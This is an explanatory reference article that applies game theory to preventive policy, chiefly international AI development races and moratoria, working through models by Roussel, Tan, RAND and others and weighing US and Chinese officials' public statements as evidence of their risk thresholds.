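# Preventive policy when other actors' risk thresholds and responses are uncertain

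## What actors do not know about each other

A preventive policy is a restriction or intervention that an actor adopts to make a future harm less likely, such as an emissions cap, a moratorium on a line of research or a limit on weapons tests. Many of these policies work only if other actors also hold back, and often no authority can make them do so. The policy's designer therefore has to reason about people who may see the danger differently and who are trying to guess what the designer's side will do. The tools for this come mainly from international relations and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

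Two states, A and B, are each able to develop a technology that might cause a catastrophe affecting both. Each can pause or continue development. Each would pause if it expected the other to, but a state that pauses alone falls behind and is still exposed to an accident in the other. The illustrative payoffs below are for A, and higher is better. B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

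| A's payoff | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 10 | 0 |
| **A carries on** | 8 | 3 |

Game theorists call this a coordination game, stag hunt, assurance game or trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one where both states pause and one where both carry on, because neither state can do better by switching alone. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 10*p* to A and carrying on is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Pausing is the better choice only when *p* is above 60%, so a state that prefers a mutual pause to every other outcome will still carry on if it thinks the chance of B pausing is 55%. The danger created by this doubt about the other state is called strategic risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find the same structure in a possible moratorium on superintelligent AI, provided states are sufficiently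 afraid of losing control of it.

### Three separate unknowns

A is unsure of at least three things. The first is the tipping point, the level of the activity at which catastrophe begins. It is a fact about the world and is the same for both states. The second is B's risk threshold, the level of risk above which B prefers restraint to carrying on. This threshold is part of what game theorists call B's type, the private characteristics that others can only estimate. The third is B's response, meaning what B will do when A pauses or carries on.

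A can know one of these without knowing the others. If scientists located the tipping point exactly, A would still have to guess whether B would accept a 5% chance of crossing it. Even if B's threshold were public too, both states could still carry on because each expects the other to, which is the bottom right corner of the table. And A can sometimes know what B is doing without knowing anything about its threshold, for instance when satellite images show that B has shut its test site.

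*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance that developing superintelligence would end in loss of control, and a 20% chance that China will develop it if the United States does not, an outcome it considers equally bad. A state that cares above all about survival then develops the technology. The two figures are easy to confuse, but the 10% is an estimate about engineering and the 20% is an estimate about another government. If the second figure were 5%, the decision would reverse, although nobody would have learned anything about the technology. More safety research would do little to help a state whose decision depends on the 20%.

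*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, while a safety threshold moves forward at a constant rate that neither firm controls. The obstacle to slowing down is that each firm may expect its rival to press ahead.

In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that A can have about B. "Mistrust" is uncertainty about B's preferences or capabilities, "misperception" is imperfect observation of what B did, and "misunderstanding" is uncertainty about what B saw and how far B now trusts A. For example, if A pauses, it may not know whether B noticed.

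### Why actors disagree about unacceptable risk

Suppose A would join a mutual pause and B would not. Sometimes this is because B has not understood the danger, but B may also value the outcomes differently. In the table, A's payoff from carrying on alone is 8. Say that carrying on alone brings A a gain of 18, and that A sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe it would count as a loss of 100. Then its payoff is 18 − 10 = 8, which is less than the 10 from pausing together. A larger gain, a lower estimated chance of catastrophe, or a smaller loss if it happened could each raise B's payoff to 12, so that B would prefer to carry on.

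| | Gain | Probability of catastrophe | Loss | Payoff from carrying on alone | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 18 | 10% | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| **B thinks it less likely** | 18 | 6% | 100 | 12 | 8% |
| **B minds it less** | 18 | 10% | 60 | 12 | 13% |
| **B gains more** | 22 | 10% | 100 | 12 | 12% |

The last column gives the probability of catastrophe above which the state would rather pause with the other than carry on alone. (In a fuller model, the payoffs against a rival that carries on would also change, but this example holds them fixed.) B's conduct looks the same from outside in all three cases. In the first, A and B have the same threshold but disagree about whether the risk exceeds it, so a good enough risk assessment could persuade B. In the other two, they agree about the risk but differ about how much of it is worth bearing, so the assessment will not change B's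 position.

The distinction is a little less clear in practice. For instance, evidence can correct a mistaken forecast of how large a military lead the technology would bring, but it can't settle how much a government ought to want that lead. Roussel and colleagues make the same split in their model. They fix the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15%, drawing on surveys of experts, but let how bad that catastrophe would be vary, because that depends on what each state values.

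Political scientists studied this problem long before AI. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, an article on military security, Jervis (1978) distinguished how much a state will give up for extra security from how much threat it perceives. His example was Britain and France between the world wars. France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did, and in the years just after the First World War it was also more willing to give up other things for safety, so it kept a larger army and moved quickly against German assertiveness. Britain thought conciliation might turn Germany into a supporter of the existing order. Better shared intelligence could have narrowed their disagreement about Germany's intentions, but it would not have changed how much each was willing to give up for security.

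### Disagreement that survives disclosure

Even when two states disagree only about probabilities, publishing the evidence may not lead them to agree. The result depends on their priors, the probabilities they held before seeing the evidence.

Suppose states A and B both assign a 10% probability to a technology causing a catastrophe. A secretly tests the technology, which is three times as likely to fail the test if it would cause a catastrophe as if it would not. It fails, so A's odds of a catastrophe rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%, while B stays at 10%. If A publishes the result and B believes it, B also moves to 25%. Disclosure resolves the disagreement because the two states had the same prior and differed only in their information.

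If B begins at 1%, the same published failure moves its odds from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%, while A is at 25%. Both have seen all the evidence and neither has made a mistake, but if both have a risk threshold of 8%, A wants a pause and B does not. Six independent failures in a row would bring A to about 99% and B to about 88%, so evidence eventually reduces a difference in priors. However, a preventive policy usually has to start before that much evidence exists.

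In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the level of mistrust can be either the true probability that a rival is hostile or the probability that the other side assigns to it, for whatever reason. The mathematics is the same either way, provided both sides know the figure. The figure's origin matters to a policy designer, however, because disclosure helps only with mistrust that comes from missing information. It does not fix mutual overconfidence, for example. If two states each put their own chance of winning a race at 70%, they cannot both be right, but neither need be hiding anything.

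### What uncertainty does in three games

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the game's payoffs. If the payoff for carrying on alone rises from 8 to 12, the coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma: A's payoff | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 10 | 0 |
| **A carries on** | 12 | 3 |

In a single play, A now does better by carrying on no matter what B does, so neither doubt nor reassurance about B's conduct changes A's rational choice. Jervis notes that if the game repeats indefinitely, it starts to resemble the coordination game, because each state would then give up its power to defect if the other did the same.

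Keep the 12, but make the outcome where both carry on the worst of all, and the game is chicken.

| Chicken: A's payoff | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 10 | 0 |
| **A carries on** | 12 | −5 |

Here A wants to do the opposite of B, so it carries on only if it thinks the probability that B will pause is above 5/7, about 71%. Doubt about B therefore encourages restraint. In the coordination game it had the reverse effect, because A would pause only if it was more than 60% sure that B would too. Baliga and Sjöström (2011) make the general point in *The Hobbesian Trap* that uncertainty causes fear and conflict where each side wants to match the other, and can promote peace where each wants to do the opposite. In Chicken, however, each side gains by convincing the other that it will never back down, and both may succeed.

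In the coordination game, two states that both want a pause can still race if each fears that the other is a type that would carry on regardless, even if that type hardly exists. Suppose A thinks B may secretly have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, which would lead B to carry on whatever A does. If A puts more than a 40% probability on this, it carries on, even if it is certain that a B with ordinary payoffs would pause. B reasons the same way about A.

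The remedies differ as well. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2017) attribute conflict in the coordination game to lack of trust and conflict in chicken to failed deterrence. In the coordination game, talks between the two sides may restore trust, but hawkish outsiders can destroy it by spreading fear. In chicken, hawkish outsiders lack that power, and dovish ones can help by persuading one side to back down. Their model also implies that the prospect of a frightening disaster may not make states careful. When the harm from conflict rises from a low level, each side will concede more to avoid it, which makes challenging the other more tempting.

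*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of strategic scenarios, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a coordination game. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the dangers are large enough that a state would not want to win alone. The tables suggest that no single label fits every race. The game depends on how the racers value the outcomes, and A and B may be playing different games.

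Actors may not even have listed all the possible outcomes. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would follow if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, and it concluded in favour of building. It left out the case in which neither built, so it could not show whether mutual restraint was worth pursuing.

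### Reciprocal fear and the security dilemma

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the problem its classic form in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND Corporation paper on whether fear of another's fear can drive two rational actors into a fight that neither wants (Schelling, 1958). The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar (Schelling, 1980). Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Business partners who each suspect the other of planning to run off with the money are in the same position.

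In Schelling's first model, such fears do not feed on each other and grow. He set the value of peace at 1, of a successful surprise attack at 0.5, of suffering one at −0.5 and of simultaneous attack at 0, and he gave each side a known probability of attacking even when it should not. If that probability is 20% for both, each side takes the danger into account and still prefers to hold back. If it is 80% for both, both attack. Both also attack if it is 80% for one and 20% for the other, because the steadier side strikes in self-defence and the erratic side expects this. Fear changes neither side's choice until one of the probabilities passes 50%, at which point both attack. A multiplier effect appeared only when Schelling let each side keep adjusting its warning system to the other's.

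Schelling assumed that both sides know the payoffs and the probabilities, which left only the problem of what each expects the other to do. Jervis added uncertainty about what the other side wants. In his security dilemma, many of the measures that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize German colonies and trade. A state that paused a technology but kept its laboratories staffed in case its rival cheated would leave the rival similarly unsure of its intentions.

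Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when statesmen failed to see it. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that only a country contemplating aggression had cause to fear the North Atlantic Treaty. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty would prove that the Soviets were contemplating aggression. Statesmen can just as easily make the opposite mistake, as British leaders did when, mindful of how the First World War had begun, they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

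The two accounts also help to separate preemption from prevention. The householder who shoots first is preempting, because he believes an attack is imminent. Prevention responds to a more distant danger, such as Jervis's worry that a state content today may later have new leaders and new aims. Baliga and Sjöström quote speeches from Thucydides that illustrate both. Envoys from Corcyra urge Athens to act first because the plotting against it has already begun, while envoys from Corinth scold Sparta for waiting until Athens has grown stronger. Writers often confuse the two terms. Katzke and Futerman call an attack on a rival's data centres "preemptive" when its purpose is to stop a technology that does not yet exist, which makes it preventive as the terms are used here. The difference matters in practice because more time to check an alarm can calm a fear of imminent attack but does very little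 for a fear about the next decade. A preventive policy, such as a pause, need not involve attacking anyone.

A designer can first estimate each actor's payoffs, which determine when restraint is worth anything to that actor, then how much risk the others will accept, and then what they will do when they are just as unsure. Each estimate depends on the one before it. Some will be wrong, so the designer needs to test the policy against bad estimates before anyone announces it. Choosing among instruments makes sense only after that test. These are commitments that depend on what others do, declared limits, signals of intention, verifiable disclosure, and a channel for warnings.

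## Work out when restraint pays for each actor

The opening example assumed payoffs of 10, 8, 3 and 0. For a real policy, someone has to work out the payoffs from what each actor gives up by holding back and how much danger its restraint removes. Roussel and colleagues do this for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking.

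### Turning a pause into payoffs

In the model, two states each choose to pause or to race, and five quantities determine their payoffs. The contest ends when one state builds superintelligence. That state's precautions determine the chance of a catastrophe, which would harm both states equally. A pause is temporary, so a state that pauses can still win.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value in the example |
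|---|---|---|
| Capability gap, Δ | How far one state leads in computing power, research and wealth | 0 (equal states) |
| Winner's advantage, *W* | How much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely; the winner gets 1 and the loser 1 − *W* | 1 (the loser gets nothing) |
| Technological uncertainty, σ | How unsure everyone is about whether superintelligence is possible and what it takes; a higher σ makes a lead count for less | 0.1 |
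| Safety level, *s* | The chance that the winner avoids catastrophe | 1 for a state that pauses, 0.85 for one that races |
| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | The loss from a catastrophe, where winning safely is a gain of 1 | Varies |

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when they are equally capable. Racing while the rival pauses has the same effect as adding 1 − *s*, here 0.15, to the racing state's capability. If the two states are otherwise equal, this raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe.

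| | A wins safely | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 50.00% | 0% |
| **A races, B pauses** | 69.49% | 12.26% |
| **A pauses, B races** | 18.24% | 12.26% |
| **Both race** | 42.50% | 15.00% |

(These figures, and the other worked numbers in this section, are this reference's own calculations from the published formulas, unless the text credits them to a source.)

### The two thresholds

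Suppose B pauses. If A pauses too, its chance of winning safely falls by 19.49 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe falls by 12.26 points. A therefore does better by pausing when *C* is above 19.49/12.26, or about 1.6.

If B races, pausing lowers A's chance of winning by 24.26 percentage points but lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 2.74 points, because B will probably win anyway and B is the one cutting corners. A then pauses only if *C* is above about 8.9.

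Roussel and colleagues call these the cooperation threshold and the unilateral break threshold. If *q* is a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, the general formulas are:

- It pauses if its rival pauses when *C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) × *q* − 1.
- It pauses even if its rival races when *C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^((1 − *s*)/σ) − 1) × *q* − 1.

Between the two thresholds, each state's best choice depends on what the other does. Here is A's payoff when *C* is 4, meaning a catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe win is good.

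| A's payoff, *C* = 4 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| **A races** | 0.20 | −0.18 |

This is a coordination game like the one in the first example, but A needs to be only 31% sure that B will pause, compared with more than 60% there. The threshold is lower because A loses only 0.13 if it pauses and B races, while it gains 0.30 if both pause. The required confidence falls quickly as *C* rises, from 79% when *C* is 2 to 13% when *C* is 6.

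*C* can also be converted into a risk threshold. If the speed gained by racing is held fixed while the danger varies, a state with a *C* of 4 would rather pause with its rival than race alone once racing carries more than about an 8% chance of catastrophe. For a state with a *C* of 1, the threshold is about 19%.

### How far the thresholds move

None of the inputs is certain, so it helps to see what each does to the result.

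| Equal states | Pauses if rival pauses, when *C* is above | Pauses even if rival races, when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Losing matters less (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing is less dangerous (*s* = 0.95) | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Greater uncertainty about the technology makes restraint easier, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins. In a coordination game, though, uncertainty about the rival makes restraint harder.

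The last row matters because the 15% danger is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while 38% to 51% of researchers in a survey of more than 2,700 saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. They chose 15% to cover a wider class of disasters, including permanent loss of control. At 5%, a catastrophe must be worse to deter a state from racing against a pausing rival. But the upper threshold falls, because *s* affects both danger and speed in the model, so a state that cuts fewer corners also gains less speed. If cutting corners on a technology adds a lot of danger but little speed, or a lot of speed but little danger, a reviewer should give the two effects separate numbers.

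### Four outcomes, and why a lead matters

When the states are equal, the thresholds create three cases, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In Preemption, *C* is below 1.6 and both states race. In Trust, *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, and a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. In Safe Harmony, *C* is above 8.9 and each state pauses whatever the other does.

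Their fourth outcome, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead of the other. The leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. The next table varies the lead and keeps *W*, *s* and σ unchanged.

| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Stable outcome when *C* = 2 | Stable outcome when *C* = 4 |
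|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both pause, or both race | Both pause, or both race |
| 73% | Both race | Both pause, or both race |
| 88% | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |

A modest lead can be worse for a pause than no lead. When *C* is 2 and the leader's chance is 73%, the laggard races whatever the leader does, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to pause alone. A large lead combined with a high *C* removes the coordination problem, because the leader will pause even if the laggard races, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. Each state therefore needs its own pair of thresholds. A reviewer who calculates one pair for "the parties" will miss the laggard, which in this model usually decides whether the pause holds.

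All of this treats *C* as one objective number that applies to both states. Roussel and colleagues leave the case where the states disagree about *C* to future work, which is a large omission. Suppose A and B are equally capable, A's *C* is 4 and B's is 1. B gets 0.57 from racing alone and 0.50 from a mutual pause, so it races. A knows this and races too, and ends up with −0.18 instead of the 0.50 it would have gotten from a mutual pause. If B's *C* were private, A would have to guess it, and B would have to guess what A had guessed.

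They argue that governments and the public increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes founded since. This is fair evidence that concern is growing, but it doesn't show whether a given government is at 1 or at 4 on the model's scale, and the model's result depends on that.

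### Does a worse catastrophe deter?

In the model above, raising *C* always helps. Two other models of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, produce conflicting results on this point.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one country gets AGI first. If either has accelerated, both lose *c* when AGI arrives. Suppose that being first is worth 10 and being second 0, and that a country at the baseline pace has a 20% chance of beating one that accelerates.

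| A's expected payoff | B at baseline | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A at baseline** | 5 | 2 − *c* |
| **A accelerates** | 8 − *c* | 5 − *c* |

If *c* is below 3, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is above 3, staying at baseline is better when the rival does the same, and the game is a coordination game. In general, the switch comes when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*) × *G*, where *x* is the slower country's chance of being first and *G* is the difference between the first and second prizes. A severe enough catastrophe therefore makes cooperation stable but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual acceleration is stable too.

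Abraham and colleagues also let the countries invest over many rounds, with a chance in each round that AGI arrives. What the countries earn before then counts too, so restraint is easier to support when AGI is likely to be further off. When *c* = 2, accelerating alone brings an advantage of 1 on the day AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a mutual baseline is still stable provided that it earns each country at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the margin has to be at least 1.

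*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. In that model, repeated play, destabilising new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the rivalry worse. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

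Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about deterrence. The player who deploys AGI first is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth *V* to the leader, and otherwise each player loses *D*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
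- Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

A player deploys once leading is better than following. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out, and leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

For example, let *I* be 8, π be 80% and *D* be 100. Each player is willing to deploy once *V* passes 10, but deployment doesn't break even until *V* reaches 35. If *V* is 20, the leader expects −12 and the follower −20, so both try to lead. If *D* rises to 1,000, players are still willing to deploy once *V* passes 10, but the break-even point moves to 260. Tan calls the range between these two values of *V* the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

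Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not attack expects to survive, so not attacking is worth about 0 rather than −20. With the same numbers, the state would not strike until *V* reached 35, or 260 with the larger *D*, so in this case a larger disaster is a stronger deterrent.

The two views differ on what a warning could achieve. Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, because it would raise everyone's estimate of *D*, and *D* plays no part in the decision. Tan's remedies, private liability and a shared prize, change the payoffs instead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, however, a disaster that raised both states' *C* from 1 to 4 would make an otherwise inevitable race avoidable.

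### The assumption that divides them

Tan attributes the difference to timing. Tan says Abraham and colleagues describe countries before the race begins, when each can still choose to cooperate, while Tan's own model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default.

That is correct, but the RAND table shows something more specific. In its right-hand column, where B accelerates, *c* appears in both rows because A's restraint removes none of the danger. The size of *c* therefore has no effect on A's choice, and the two models give the same best response to a rival that is going ahead. The difference is that Tan's model has no left-hand column, where B holds back. Tan compares leading only with following, not with a world in which neither deploys, which in the example would give both players 0. The British memorandum on the Seistan railway left out the same case.

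The case for restraint therefore depends on whether waiting lowers the risk to the actor who waits. The size of a catastrophe matters to a decision only in proportion to how much the decision changes the catastrophe's probability. If restraint doesn't change that probability, the case for it is no stronger when the catastrophe is ten times as large.

In Tan's model, delay has a benefit because longer safety research makes deployment safer. But a player that waits never gets this benefit, because in the comparison its rival deploys at that moment.

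Economists have also modelled cases where a second racer adds to the danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, with a probability of catastrophe that depends on how many of them advance. The table below compares this with the other three.

| Danger of catastrophe | Neither races | One races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states | 0% | 12% | 15% |
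| Abraham and colleagues | None | Full cost | Full cost |
| Tan, example above | Left out | 20% | 20% |
| Gan, illustrative values | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The difference between the first and second columns is the risk that A's restraint removes if B is restrained, and the difference between the second and third is the risk it removes if B races. For Roussel and colleagues, the second difference is small but not zero, because a state that pauses may still win and would then win safely. They therefore find that a state will pause alone if *C* is high enough, but because the difference is small, *C* has to reach 8.9.

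In Gan's illustration, the last step is the bigger one, which changes the kind of game that fear produces. Gan values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, so each country advances whatever the other does. If survival is worth between 3 and 8, the game is chicken. Each country pauses regardless only if survival is worth more than 8. A designer who expects greater alarm to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game may therefore produce a contest over who backs down instead.

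### Telling which model fits

A reviewer can begin by filling in a row of that table for their case, using the best available risk assessment. Tan suggests that the cancellation effect also covers gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The row for two laboratories counts against this. If each has a 5% chance of a leak that starts a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic is nearly 10% with both open and 5% with one. Closing one laboratory cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points whether or not the other stays open, and the worse the pandemic would be, the stronger the case for closing it. The cancellation effect is more plausible where a single event causes all the harm and someone is certain to trigger it.

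Whether restraint pays can also differ between the leader and the follower. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has run ahead of safety, so only the leader can lower it by slowing down. Of the paper's two main strategies, racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low. In a middle range, both are. When the danger is high enough, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains from a short pause even against a rival that never stops. The difference in payoff between racing and pausing can be small. In one middle-range example, a leader facing a rival that never stops gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down first.

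Gan's simulations support the same conclusion. The estimated chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months and 27% if both do, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the leader's pause. The scenario assumes a 75% danger from unpaced development, so the comparison between these estimates is more useful than the estimates themselves.

They also depend on what happens after one country finishes first. Gan's main case assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme, for instance by a defensive intervention. Under that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%. If both programmes run to completion, the same pause leaves it at 79%. A reviewer should therefore ask whether one actor's safe success would protect everyone from another's later failure. If it would not, a pause by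 the leader may only postpone the accident.

The next question is whether the rival would continue even if its opponents held back. Tan's comparison is right if the rival has already committed itself or would go ahead whatever its opponents did, but not if it is racing because it expects them to race. Useful evidence includes whether the rival has slowed down before when others did, whether its programme could stop without collapsing, and whether its own payoffs put it above the cooperation threshold. Public statements from both sides that the race is already on are weak evidence, since two states in a coordination game would make them too.

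Lastly, the reviewer should ask how safe each actor thinks it is compared with its rival. Tan shows that if a player believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 70%, the catastrophe term *D* no longer cancels out. It adds *D* × 10% to the value of going first, so the worse the player thinks a catastrophe would be, the more eager it is to deploy. If a player instead trusts its rival's precautions more than its own, waiting lowers the risk, and a larger *D* gives it more reason to let the rival lead. Both actors can believe they are the safer one, even though at least one must be wrong, and telling them how terrible the catastrophe would be then speeds up the race.

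## Estimate what risk the other actors will accept

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a rival with a *C* of 4 would join a mutual pause, but an equally capable rival with a *C* of 1 would not. No government publishes its *C*, so a designer has to infer it from the actor's stated limits, its past choices, its spending on precaution, its officials' behavior in exercises, and expert opinion. All of this evidence can mislead. The procedure is to collect as much of it as possible, decide whether each piece is evidence of how likely the actor thinks a catastrophe is or of how much it would mind one, and write down a range rather than a single figure.

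### Keep the belief and the threshold apart

B joins a pause when the danger it sees is above its risk threshold, so a reviewer has to estimate both. In the model, if A pauses, racing raises B's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Let *r* be the chance, as B sees it, that a win by racing ends in catastrophe. Racing is worth 0.82 × [1 − *r*(1 + *C*)] to B, and pausing is worth 0.50. If the speed gained by racing stays the same, B prefers to pause when *r*(1 + *C*) is above about 0.39, so a larger *C* lowers the *r* at which B prefers to pause.

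| Danger B sees in racing, *r* | B joins a mutual pause if its *C* is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 38 |
| 5% | 6.8 |
| 10% | 2.9 |
| 18% | 1.2 |

A government that estimates the risk of catastrophe at 1% would have to fear a catastrophe about thirty times as much before pausing as a government that estimates the risk at 18%.

An interviewer can separate a government's risk threshold from its estimate of the danger by asking an official what the government would do if an assessment it trusted put the danger at 10%, then at 3%, then at 1%. The threshold is the point where the answer changes, whatever the official privately believes about the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a related method with 272 experts, who gave a probability distribution for the severity of each harm over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumed cost-effective efforts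 to reduce the risks. These distributions show how uncertain each expert is, but not how much harm the expert would accept, which has to be asked separately.

### Stated limits

Some industries publish their thresholds. American aviation guidance sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses these limits as precedents for the most capable AI systems.

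According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers usually express their limits by naming a capability that would trigger specific safeguards, or by measuring "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because the framework didn't specify how much risk the company would accept. Its nearest thing to a limit was a description of an AI that could help a non-expert build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That description shows which capability worries the company, but not whether the company would accept a 1% or a 10% chance of disaster.

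Governments have said even less about what numerical level of risk they would accept, so the reviewer has to interpret their public statements. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on companies to advance their models more slowly. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance.

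Guo's answer sounds like a refusal to slow down, but it may have been a response to Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security. *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, in the state-backed Global Times, reports that the question also mentioned that claim. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced technology to China, and NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* quotes the Global Times calling his plan a "Cold War playbook". A government could reject a slowdown that would keep it in second place and still accept one on equal terms.

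Other Chinese statements give mixed evidence. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* describes an updated safety framework from China's cyberspace regulator, which stresses the need to watch whether the technology could outrun human control. In November Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Two weeks later Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount", according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026). Gao advises the government but does not speak for it, so his remark is better evidence of the advice Xi hears than of the risk Xi would accept.

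Trump was blunter, calling the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Mint. That is a claim about how likely a takeover is. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after meeting Xi in Washington in September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year.

A large lead is an odd reason to race if the danger is real. In the model, a leader with an 88% chance of winning would rather pause with its rival than race alone when racing carries a 15% danger of catastrophe, even if it thought a catastrophe no worse than losing. Trump's two statements are consistent if he puts the danger near zero, in which case no plausible *C* would lead him to pause. They could also be an opening position in a negotiation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China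 AI safety talks*, thought that confidence in the American lead made Trump freer to hold talks, but considered an arms control treaty very unlikely.

The US and Chinese governments did agree on some things. In September they set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trump spoke against global AI rules while Xi urged coordination on safety. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

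None of these agreements requires either country to slow its research. They show that both governments see enough danger to take a precaution that requires little sacrifice, which is true of almost any government that sees any danger at all.

### Past choices and spending

What an actor has done is usually better evidence than what it has said, but in a coordination game it is easy to misread. If B races while it expects A to race, this shows only that B's *C* is below 8.9. It may be very willing to join a mutual pause. If B races when it is confident that A has paused, its *C* is below 1.6. Only the second observation shows that B is unwilling, and there have been few chances to make it with advanced AI. (These limits are for equally capable states that see a 15% danger.)

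In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites this as part of an American narrative that a race has already begun. Someone who believes that narrative could have almost any risk threshold and still recommend racing, so the recommendation is better evidence of the commission's view of China than of how much danger it would accept.

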